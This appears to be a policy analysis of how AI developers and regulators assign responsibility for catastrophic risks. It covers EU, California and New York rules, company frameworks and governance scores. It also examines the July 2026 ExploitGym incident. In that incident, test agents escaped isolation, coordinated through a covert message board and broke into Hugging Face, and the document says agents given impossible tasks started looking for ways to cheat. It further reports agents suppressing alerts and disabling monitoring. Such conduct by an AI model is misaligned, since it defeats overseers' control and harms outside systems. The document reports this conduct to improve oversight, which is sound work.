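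### Who has signed, and what the Commission can enforce

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission enforces the Act and not the code, so a company does not commit an offence just by lacking a chief risk officer. The Commission would have to show that the company had failed in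 a legal duty, such as assessing systemic risks.

When the Commission published the code in 2025, the independent experts who had led the drafting had doubts about the Commission's own capacity. They expected only about five to 15 companies to be subject to these duties, but still wanted the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office expanded to 100 staff. They warned that the office's employees faced so many urgent deadlines that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier", and recommended a dedicated foresight unit. The regulator therefore had the same problem with spotting new scenarios that the code was meant to solve inside companies.

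### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The statute doesn't define those practices or require a named officer, a board committee or an auditor. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found only partial or vague alignment.

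SB 53 is more specific about internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company. The framework must cover:

- how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before using a model "extensively internally";
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Someone therefore has to prepare regular reports on models the public may never see. This is an advance, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation.

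Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the changes brought the act into line with California's law, after Hochul complained that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

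The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote the state's law and made it less specific about internal responsibility. The original required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The new text instead uses California's phrase about internal governance practices. The two states' laws still differ in a few ways.

| Point | California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 |
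|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail" how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Who sets the schedule for internal-use summaries, if not every three months | The developer | The developer, with the state's agreement |
| People the developer must name | None | Three contacts for government inquiries |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

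New York's three contacts are the closest that either state comes to requiring names. The contacts receive questions from officials, so they need no authority over a model. But the developer must update the list whenever it changes materially, so a regulator should at least be able to reach somebody. The regulator will be a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and is used to asking them who manages each risk.

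### How OpenAI's allocation compares with the code

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is both its published framework for California and the public summary of the fuller framework that the European code requires. Its section on responsibility, which is less than a page long, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for legal compliance and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for the rest.

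| Responsibility in the code | What OpenAI's two documents provide |
|---|---|
| Oversight | The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited for EU purposes. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the Preparedness Framework |
| Ownership | The chief executive or a designated person accepts the remaining risk. Neither document assigns particular risks to the heads of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | The Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence. Neither document names an independent executive |
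| Assurance | "Ongoing legal and compliance reviews", with no mention of internal audit |

Naming companies settles who is liable, but not who manages the risk at each level of the organisation, which is the question in the code. The only new body named in the section is the Irish board, which could perhaps refuse to offer a model in Europe. OpenAI does not explain whether the board could stop a training run in the United States or an internal test like the one in July 2026.

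The independent monitor is the hardest role to identify. Since July 2026, OpenAI's safety teams have reported to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. Under the code's standard arrangement, the executive who does the monitoring must not also be responsible for research, so Glaese would probably not qualify. OpenAI could be relying on its chief compliance officer, or on an arrangement of its own that it has explained to the Commission, but the public document doesn't make this clear.

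OpenAI is more specific about changes to the framework than about the risks themselves. The Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership can all propose changes. The legal department decides which updates are necessary. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board, and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. Any of these seven offices or groups can ask for a better plan for a scenario such as an escaped model, but the document doesn't make any of them responsible for producing it.

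It is unclear whether OpenAI has had a Head of Preparedness since the summer 2026 reorganisation, so one of the seven posts may already be vacant.

The governance framework lists harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, but that document no longer tracks persuasion, and its process was designed for other dangers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release will work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but relying on monitoring makes it more important to know who does it.

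OpenAI's wording on internal use is narrower than California's. OpenAI applies its risk process to internal models "in some cases", for risks that come from a model getting around oversight. California's law mentions that danger only as one example of the risks from internal use. Another internal risk is that an employee could use an unrestricted research model to help design a pathogen, without any misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI's security programme does screen employees and monitor them for unusual activity, but the framework doesn't clearly apply its risk assessment to this kind of misuse.

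### Anthropic's and Google's documents

The clearest thing Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework adds on responsibility is the role of AI Incident Commander. Under the European code, owning a risk includes managing the response to serious incidents, so this role covers part of that ownership. The Responsible Scaling Policy covers most of the rest.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the main role in Anthropic's policy, doesn't match any single role in the code because it is part owner and part monitor. The code's standard arrangement excludes anyone who runs research from being the independent monitor. If Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, is still the Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic needs another executive as the monitor, but the policy doesn't identify one.

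Anthropic comes closer to the code on oversight because its board has a safety and risk committee. Its yearly outside review falls short of the code's standard for assurance, which covers whether the procedures are adequate as well as whether staff followed them. A reviewer could confirm that staff ran every required test for self-copying without checking whether the tests would catch a model that was hiding the ability.

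Google's one general sentence about allocating responsibilities is worded much like the code's commitment, so it shows that Google knows what it has to do, but not how it has done it. Google removed the names of its three councils from the framework in September 2025, two months after the Commission published the code.

Neither omission proves that a company has broken the code. Signatories must describe how they allocate responsibility in the full framework they give the AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, with sensitive material removed, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Google's full framework may therefore name every owner.

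### SaferAI's study of 12 frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The criteria come from the proposal by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, which draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Within each area, criteria that the researchers considered more important count for more. A framework gets one of seven marks on each criterion, from 0% if it doesn't mention the subject to 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than tentative ones such as "we may consider". One researcher made the first assessment of governance, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. The researchers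 counted only what was in the framework itself, so a good practice described only in a research paper earned nothing.

For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of them on governance and accountability. The reviewers relied mostly on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, along with a survey that five of the companies answered, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

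| Company | Governance score, Stelling and colleagues | Governance and accountability grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B |
| G42 | 38% | Not graded |
| OpenAI | 35% | C |
| Microsoft | 24% | Not graded |
| NVIDIA | 23% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 22% | Not graded |
| Naver | 17% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | F |
| Meta | 15% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | C- |
| Magic | 10% | Not graded |
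| Cohere | 7% | Not graded |

The index also gave Alibaba Cloud a D- and failed Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral had signed the European code, but SaferAI's researchers found that it had not published the safety framework it promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

The median governance score in SaferAI's study was 20%. Companies did best at describing how they decide whether to launch a model, with nine of the 12 scoring at least 50%. They did much worse at describing the people who should challenge or check that decision.

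| Governance criterion | Best score | Companies that scored zero |
|---|---|---|
| A management committee for risk | G42, 90% | 10 |
| An oversight body besides the board | Anthropic, 75% | 10 |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | 9 |
| A central team that coordinates all AI risk work | NVIDIA, 50% | 9 |
| Internal audit of AI risk | Microsoft, 50% | 7 |

Scores for risk ownership were somewhat higher, but six companies still scored 10% or less. Microsoft scored highest, at 75%, because its framework delegates risk management to designated senior executives. Anthropic scored 50% because the researchers couldn't tell whether its Responsible Scaling Officer owned all AI risks or was there to advise and challenge. The same ambiguity makes the role hard to match with the European code.

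In the study's risk identification category, no company scored above 10% on having a process to find kinds of risk that nobody had listed before. OpenAI promised a dedicated workstream for this in its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, but not in the version that SaferAI scored.

The researchers took the best score on every criterion and calculated that a company that copied all its rivals' strongest governance commitments would reach 75%, nearly four times the median. They suggest that governance is mainly a problem of adoption, because other industries worked out risk committees and internal audit long ago. The gap between the median and the best combined score was much smaller for risk analysis, where the best available commitments would reach only 28%, possibly because good methods do not exist yet. If this is right, companies could improve governance faster than any other area.

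### How reliable the scores are

The governance scores call for some caution. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second. The researchers disclose this, and it doesn't mean they favoured G42, but a company SaferAI had helped was likely to do well on SaferAI's criteria. The paper also gives inconsistent governance scores for OpenAI and G42, which are 35% and 38% in the results table but 39% and 42% in the discussion. These differences don't change which companies rank near the top, but they are as large as some of the gaps between companies in the middle of the table.

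Some of the scores are also out of date. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, and OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which predates both the governance framework and the events of summer 2026.

Among the companies covered by both assessments, Anthropic ranks first and OpenAI second in each. SaferAI put xAI narrowly ahead of Meta, with Google DeepMind last, while the index has those three in reverse order. The different dates may explain part of this, but the main reason is probably that the assessments count different things. Google's framework contains few firm commitments about governance, while Google as a whole publishes a lot of other safety material. SaferAI's ranking is more useful for learning what Google has promised, and the index is more useful for a general impression of the company.

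The assessments aren't fully independent, even where they agree. SaferAI's researchers note that their criteria resemble parts of the European code, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' policies with the code in an earlier edition of its index. If the code's model of governance suited AI developers badly, neither assessment would be likely to show it.

### What a score can prove

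A score for a published framework is good evidence of what a company has promised and whether that promise has weakened. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside testers check its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such testers unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores accordingly, and anyone can compare the two texts.

A published framework is much weaker evidence of what a company does than of what it promises. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a public summary of a model's abilities and tests, although it had promised to share evaluation results. Similarly, Silicon Valley Bank would have earned credit on several of the criteria where AI developers do worst, for roles that its supervisors found ineffective. The researchers acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment exists, not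 whether it works, so a company could reach the 75% figure by copying sentences without hiring anybody.

A company can also have an effective role that its framework doesn't mention. Amazon and Meta both scored zero for internal audit because their frameworks don't mention the internal auditors they have. An omission is stronger evidence that a company has no such auditors if companies that have them usually mention them. Suppose half of all developers have auditors who examine AI safety. If 80% of those developers would mention it in their frameworks, then a company that doesn't mention it has only about a 17% chance of having such auditors. If only 20% would mention it, the chance is still about 44%, only slightly below the original 50%.

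California and New York can both penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, which gives companies a reason to be vague about who is responsible for what. A company that writes "the head of security will approve every internal use of a new model" breaks its framework the first time someone forgets, but it would almost never break one that said "appropriate leaders review internal use". New York's requirement for detail should help a little, but only if the state is willing to reject vague frameworks.

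This effect is weaker than it might be. California's maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the penalty gives it little reason to avoid naming an owner. The European maximum would be roughly $2 billion at the same rate of revenue, but the Commission can see more than the public can, so publishing less offers little protection against a fine.

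Signatories to the European code must record the processes and key decisions in their risk management and show these records to the AI Office on request. An official could ask OpenAI who accepted Astra's remaining risk, Google which council approved its latest response plan, and either company for the budget of the person responsible. The answers would be better evidence than any score. The Commission could also publish the number of companies that had named an owner for each systemic risk without revealing trade secrets.

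## How a scenario ends up with no owner

A particular scenario may have no owner at an AI developer, though companies rarely choose this. It can happen because managers change jobs before a remote danger seems urgent, because several units each expect another to deal with it, or because the danger doesn't match anything on the company's list of risks.

### Why short tenures discourage planning

Suppose a scenario has a 0.5% chance of happening in any given year. The chance that it happens at least once in *t* years is 1 − 0.995<sup>*t*</sup>, or about 0.75% over 18 months and 9.5% over 20 years. If managers stay in the job for 18 months each, about 13 of them will hold it in those 20 years. Each can be more than 99% confident of leaving before the scenario happens, even though the company faces almost a one-in-ten chance of disaster over the whole period.

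Budgets also discourage managers from owning a scenario. Suppose preparation costs $4 million a year and halves the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster, from 0.5% to 0.25%. The expected saving is $25 million a year, about six times the cost. But a manager who spends $6 million over 18 months has only about a 0.4% chance of preventing a disaster in that time, and a successor who cuts the programme will almost certainly not face a disaster as a result.

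OpenAI's heads of preparedness have had even less time. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela held the job for about eight months, and The Next Web puts Dylan Scandinaro's time in the job at around five months. An event with a 0.5% chance of happening each year has about a 0.2% chance of happening in five months. Turnover above them was high too. Business Insider counted 12 executives who left OpenAI in 2026 by mid-August.

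This calculation treats the yearly chance as constant, which suits earthquakes better than AI. If the yearly chance is 5%, the chance over 18 months is 7.4%, and a manager has much more reason to prepare. Many managers also want to prevent a catastrophe whether or not anyone would blame them for it. Short tenures therefore probably matter most for dangers that staff consider remote, and less for cyberattacks, which developers have already seen.

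### The volunteer's dilemma

Even managers who stay may leave a danger for somebody else to handle. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). In his model, each of *n* units decides whether to act. Every unit gains a benefit *b* if at least one acts, and nothing if none does. A unit that acts also loses a smaller amount, *c*.

The chance that nobody acts follows in four steps:

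1. Let *q* be the chance that any one unit stays idle.
2. A unit that acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. A unit that stays idle gets *b* only if one of the other *n* − 1 units acts, so on average it gets *b*(1 − *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup>).
3. Units leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to them. Setting the two amounts equal gives *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup> = *c*/*b*.
4. Nobody acts when all *n* units stay idle, which has a chance of *q*<sup>*n*</sup>, or (*c*/*b*)<sup>*n*/(*n*−1)</sup>.

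The table shows the results when acting costs a tenth of what it gains, so that *c*/*b* is 0.1.

| Units that could act | Chance that a given unit acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |

Adding units makes it more likely that nobody acts, because each one becomes more willing to rely on the others. As the number of units grows, that chance approaches 10%.

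Diekmann's model is much simpler than a company. It assumes that all the units see the danger, that any one of them could deal with it alone, and that they all have the same to gain and lose. It also assumes that they decide once, at the same time, without talking to one another. Real teams can talk, which should make inaction less likely, but they may also fail to recognise the danger, which would make it more likely. The percentages are therefore only illustrations.

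The formula applies when every unit follows the same strategy. The model also has stable outcomes in which one particular unit acts and the rest stay idle, and naming an owner selects one of these. The other units know that the owner will act, so they have no reason to act themselves. The owner knows that nobody else will act, so it gets *b* − *c* if it acts and nothing if it doesn't. Acting is better, so the chance that nobody acts falls to zero, even without a threat of punishment.

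An owner who is on holiday or otherwise unreachable 5% of the time leaves a 5% chance that nobody acts, which is hardly better than having five units and no owner.

Naming an owner also fails if the plan isn't worth the owner's effort. Suppose writing a plan takes a manager one unit of effort, and having it would be worth 100 units to that manager if the disaster struck. If the chance of disaster is 0.5% a year, the plan's expected value over 18 months is 0.75 units, so even a sole owner wouldn't write it. Over 20 years it would be 9.5 units. A company can make the plan worth writing by giving the owner staff to do the work, or by having someone inspect the plan every year and hold the owner to account.

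The benefit in these examples includes only what people inside the company gain. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), a press release about its lawsuit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office objects to the public bearing the cost of protection from the company's experiments. If managers fully counted harm outside the company, *c*/*b* might be 0.001 instead of 0.1. The chance that none of five units acted would then fall from 5.6% to about 0.02%.

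### Four kinds of gap

Some scenarios involve the work of several teams. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that agents' behaviour doesn't "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Dealing with it can require staff from alignment, safety, security and post-training (the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training). Each team may do its own part well while nobody is responsible for the scenario as a whole.

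Other scenarios fit no category in the company's safety framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has four capability thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and one covers automated research. None covers a customer who uses a model to attack a power grid. The four are only a minimum, so Anthropic's staff can add threats to a Risk Report, and the company has other policies on misuse. But the policy doesn't require anyone to assess the power grid threat until somebody decides to add it.

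A developer can also name a risk category before it has finished setting the thresholds. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for loss of control, but the company calls them "exploratory" except where they concern AI that improves itself. Harmful manipulation, which it also treats as exploratory, has no published tiers. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI says nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting, and it is still developing threat models. Someone may be in charge of the research in each case, but if a threshold triggers the duty to act and nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it, that duty may never begin.

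The gap is hardest to close when the decision-maker is the threat. Suppose a chief executive uses an unrestricted internal model to break into a competitor's systems. If an employee reported this through the usual chain of command, the report would go to the chief executive. Anthropic recommends that controls cover even a company's chief executive, but it recommends this for the whole industry and doesn't promise to do it on its own.

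Its policy also doesn't specify who would receive a finding about the chief executive from the planned AI searches of development logs. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must reach a board member, but the policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive.

### Who was responsible for the Hugging Face test

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym to measure what its models could do with some safeguards switched off. The models' agents were supposed to work separately in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face. Most of the trouble came from an experimental research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

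Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents divided up their work and coordinated it with labels such as "owner".

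OpenAI's account makes it possible to trace what its staff knew and who decided what.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The team, which OpenAI hasn't named. Whom it told is unknown |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert linked unusual activity to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
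| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service, and replaced it | Incident responders. Their leaders were unaware of the message board |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | Unknown |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe | Unknown |
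| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led responders to suspect that its agents were behind the attack | Incident responders, who stopped the test |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped training and running the research model | Unknown |

Hugging Face had meanwhile detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help, as KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported.

OpenAI has not said which team ran the test or who approved it. The job probably looked like measurement rather than risk management, but the quality of the test turned out to matter for safety. Zeff reported that OpenAI found more than a hundred impossible tasks in ExploitGym. METR's investigators found that agents with impossible tasks usually started the search for ways to cheat. Whoever was responsible for removing broken tasks was therefore also responsible, perhaps without knowing it, for a cause of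 the attack.

Responsibility for securing the test is a little clearer. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, leads security at OpenAI, and the company lists isolation and network controls among the safeguards that failed. These controls varied between research tasks. OpenAI doesn't say whether security staff set them or researchers could choose their own, so we can't tell whether Stuckey had authority over the ones that failed.

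Security staff were responsible for watching the agents and responded to alerts from a monitoring tool. OpenAI also had a system that examined models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but used it mainly on internal coding assistants and not on research experiments. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Leaving out research experiments was a clear gap in coverage, and it was also a gap in ownership if nobody had the job of deciding which activities to monitor. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone did.

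One team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the internet, though The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* attributes that knowledge to the company as a whole. On 6 July, 41 days after the team's observation, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know that the message board existed. Stuckey later wrote on X, "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". When Zeff asked about this, a spokesperson repeated that, in hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier, but didn't explain why the warning hadn't reached those leaders.

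METR's investigation doesn't establish who was responsible. It didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation process, OpenAI's planned fixes, or the earlier incidents during training. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR reported that it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions.

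OpenAI has promised "clear visibility and ownership" for safety, security and alignment concerns. It will specify which teams must join a response, and who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify affected companies and approve a restart. The last item would cover the decision to resume testing on 7 July. The detail of this list suggests that OpenAI's staff had found confusion over who could do what, although companies often promise clearer responsibilities after an accident.

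### Mistakes that weren't ownership gaps

Some of what went wrong would probably have gone wrong even if every scenario had had an owner. On 27 June, the on-call staff had a relevant alert, knew about the message board and were the right people to give advice. They advised against stopping the test, and the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. They judged the situation poorly, but it was already theirs to deal with, so naming another owner would not have helped. Better training or a stricter rule for stopping tests might have.

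The responders in early July also did the job they were assigned. They shut down the compromised service the day they investigated it and reported a security flaw to the supplier the next day. The agents then got out through a different flaw that the supplier hadn't known about. Nobody could have assigned an engineer to repair that flaw in advance, but someone could have been assigned to ask what would happen if the isolation failed.

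There is no public evidence that the 41 days of silence were a volunteer's dilemma, in which people stay quiet because they expect a colleague to speak up. The team that saw the message board in May might have thought it was harmless, or told a manager who thought so. The agents' behaviour was also new, and people can fail to report a danger because they don't recognise it. The evidence for an ownership gap is strongest for May, when no known rule specified where the team should send its observation, and weakest for 27 June.

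### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. He argues that it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint alleges that staff ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and that OpenAI broke its internal policies. If the last allegation is true, the attack was partly a failure of enforcement, because at least some of the necessary duties were already in writing and somebody neglected them.

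The state and the company also give different impressions of how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on its own systems started the investigation on 19 July, and its staff then contacted Hugging Face. In both versions, OpenAI found out about a week after the break-in began.

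Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two figures may be based on different definitions. Somebody at OpenAI still decides which incidents to make public, and the company hasn't identified that person.

Another allegation concerns monitoring. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A developer therefore needs someone responsible for checking that the monitors still work, preferably through a system the agents can't reach.

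OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. His reply has some force, since Zeff reported similar episodes involving models from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot. But each company still needs someone inside it who owns the problem, even if every company shares it.

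The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, along with 100 unnamed defendants. It doesn't name OpenAI OpCo LLC, the company that OpenAI's governance framework makes responsible for complying with California's AI law. The omission is understandable, because the suit rests on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. There are no reports that the break-in caused the death or injury that would make a loss of control reportable under the AI law, though the law's provision on deceptive models might apply.

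The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, two defendants would owe at most $400,000 in total, less than the annual salary OpenAI offered its Head of Preparedness. The allegations remain unproven, and a court might count violations very differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged conduct. The court orders Bonta is seeking could affect ownership more than the money would, because a judge could require OpenAI to give a named officer authority over dangerous tests.

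### The cryptography discovery of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the work doesn't break RSA-2048, a standard that banks and shops use online.

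Both companies say the discovery poses no immediate threat to the public, but it could be an early step toward a catastrophe in which criminals steal or rediscover the methods, improve them, and attack payment systems before banks have replaced the affected algorithms. The table applies the six jobs of ownership to that scenario, using what was public on the day of the announcement.

| Job | What is public | Who holds it inside the companies |
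|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Each company found weaknesses while testing unreleased models | Unknown |
| Planning | Both told the US government first, withheld their methods, and moved their own switch to newer standards up to the first half of 2027 | Unknown |
| Paying | Unknown | Unknown |
| Accepting | Both judged that there was no immediate threat to the public | Unknown |
| Responding | The US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch | Unknown |
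| Checking | Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid | Unknown. Nobody has said who reviews how the companies handled it |

The information on the two government agencies comes from The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The newer standards use post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect them.

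Someone may be in charge even where the owner is listed as unknown. Two competitors agreed on a joint statement, briefed a government and changed their own schedules, which would have been very difficult without people who had the authority to decide. The companies also have good reason not to name the people who know the methods, since spies would want those names. But they could say which office is responsible without naming anyone.

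The scenario fits OpenAI's framework better than Anthropic's. OpenAI has tiers for cyberattacks, including the discovery of unknown flaws in critical systems, so its cybersecurity lead is a natural owner. The nearest threshold in Anthropic's policy covers automated research in important fields, but for now the company tests only for research on AI itself. Anthropic evidently acted without a matching threshold, so a danger that falls outside a framework can still get attention, though handling it well depends more on who happens to be there.

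The decision about which research results are safe to publish has no visible owner. On 30 November, five days before the joint statement, Anthropic published four papers on a different family of cryptography, including a new attack. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the attack didn't break the US post-quantum standards, but expected the attack to improve. Within a week, Anthropic had published one set of results and withheld another. Both choices seem reasonable, but somebody had to make them, and a mistake could help attackers everywhere.

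Most of the work of preventing this catastrophe falls to organizations outside both companies. Banks, hospitals and governments must replace their own encryption, and no AI developer can order them to. An owner at Anthropic or OpenAI could still guard the methods, watch for signs that others had found them, and decide when a further advance justified another warning.

### Remedies and what they cost

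Four fairly simple measures would reduce the number of scenarios without an owner. The estimates below are for an imaginary developer that tracks 40 scenarios. They assume that each entry takes a day to update every quarter, that ten unclaimed scenarios a year need two weeks of work each, that each scenario's deputy needs two days of preparation a year, and that handing over a scenario takes two hours.

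| Remedy | Staff time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A register of scenarios | 160 days a year | Opponents in a lawsuit may demand to see it |
| A default owner for unclaimed scenarios | 100 days a year | Other teams may stop looking for dangers |
| Named deputies | 80 days a year | More people learn dangerous secrets |
| A handover rule | 10 days per reorganisation | Useful reorganisations take longer |

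With two reorganisations a year, the total comes to 360 days, or fewer than two full-time jobs. Even if the true figure were ten times as high, it would be small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, so the drawbacks in the last column matter more than the salaries.

A register can list only the scenarios that someone has thought of, though reverse stress testing can help find more. It also creates legal risk, because if a company lists "agents escape from a test" and that then happens, a plaintiff will use the entry to show that the company knew of the danger. Lawyers may therefore press for fewer and vaguer entries. A board can resist by accepting some legal risk and requiring every entry to be specific enough to test.

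A default owner, such as the person who keeps the register, solves the volunteer's dilemma for unclaimed scenarios. In May 2026, the team that saw the message board would have had an obvious person to send its report to. But other managers could hand the default owner any scenario they didn't want. A deadline would limit this. If the default owner can't find a permanent owner within 30 days, they should refer the question to the board committee responsible for safety and name each manager who refused.

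A deputy can cover a scenario when its owner is away. Appointing one is easy for ordinary scenarios but risky for secret ones, because each extra person who knows a secret, such as an unpublished weakness in encryption, is another person a spy could bribe. In those cases, the deputy could know whom to call and what to switch off without knowing the technical details.

Under a handover rule, a reorganisation can't take effect until a new owner has accepted each affected scenario in writing. In July 2026, OpenAI would have had to list the affected scenarios and their new owners, which could have cleared up much of the later dispute over its Preparedness team. The rule can't make someone who resigns stay until a new owner accepts, so their deputy would have to take over until the company found a successor. The rule would also delay some useful reorganisations. A company that urgently needs to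 move its biologists closer to its engineers could do so at once and name temporary owners the same day.

These measures don't fix unfinished thresholds. For each category it calls exploratory, a developer could set a provisional trigger, such as any sign that agents are working together without permission, and name the person who must investigate. This would produce false alarms and take researchers away from other work. OpenAI made a similar tradeoff when it paused work on Astra before knowing whether the model had reached the Critical level.

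Planning for misuse by a chief executive needs an owner whom the chief executive can't dismiss. A director on the board's safety committee could hold that job, with a small budget for outside investigators and direct access to the logs of how executives use internal models. This is politically the hardest remedy, because the company's most powerful person would have to accept surveillance. It also gives that director access to sensitive information, so a second director should review each search of the logs.
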